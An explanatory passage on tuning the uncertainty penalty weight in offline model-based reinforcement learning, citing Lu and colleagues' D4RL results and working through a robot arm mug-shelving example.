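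Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence on choosing the weight on the uncertainty penalty without real trials. Their program adjusts the weight during policy training to satisfy a fixed constraint, much as SAC adjusts how randomly its policy acts. With the same constraint, uncertainty estimate and rollout length on all twelve D4RL datasets, the average score was 49.0. This is 43% higher than MOPO's, even though MOPO's settings were tuned separately for each dataset. It is 16 points lower than when Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each dataset, which gives a rough idea of how much real trials improve the score. They chose the common settings after studying Hopper and HalfCheetah, so only Walker2d tested those settings in an environment they hadn't already studied.

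If engineers have logs from several policies, they can also train the ensemble without one policy's data, then compare its disagreement with its actual errors on that data. If the reward error is no more than three times the disagreement in 95% of cases, a weight of 3 covers those errors for a single step. The remaining 5% are worth inspecting, because a large error with almost no disagreement is a mistake the ensemble's models share, and no reasonable weight would cover it. Errors in the next state need a larger weight because they also affect later rewards. The workshop can't run this check yet because one program produced all of its logs.

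A penalty weight that suits one uncertainty estimate may not suit another. Lu and colleagues found that penalties based on the largest value in an ensemble change considerably as the number of networks grows, while the ensemble standard deviation stays fairly stable.

Small uncertainties also add up over a long task. Suppose shelving a mug takes 17 steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, and standing still has none. After discounting, the uncertainties total 0.31 and the reward is 0.84. If the uncertainty penalty has a weight above about 2.7, the arm scores highest by never moving, which is how the robots behaved when their penalty was too large.

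If the weight is too high, the policy stands still in the model as well as on the real arm, so engineers can detect the problem without running the arm. Testing in the model won't reveal a weight that is too low, because a policy that exploits the model appears to succeed there. It is therefore safer to start with a high weight and lower it only until the arm begins to shelve mugs in the model.
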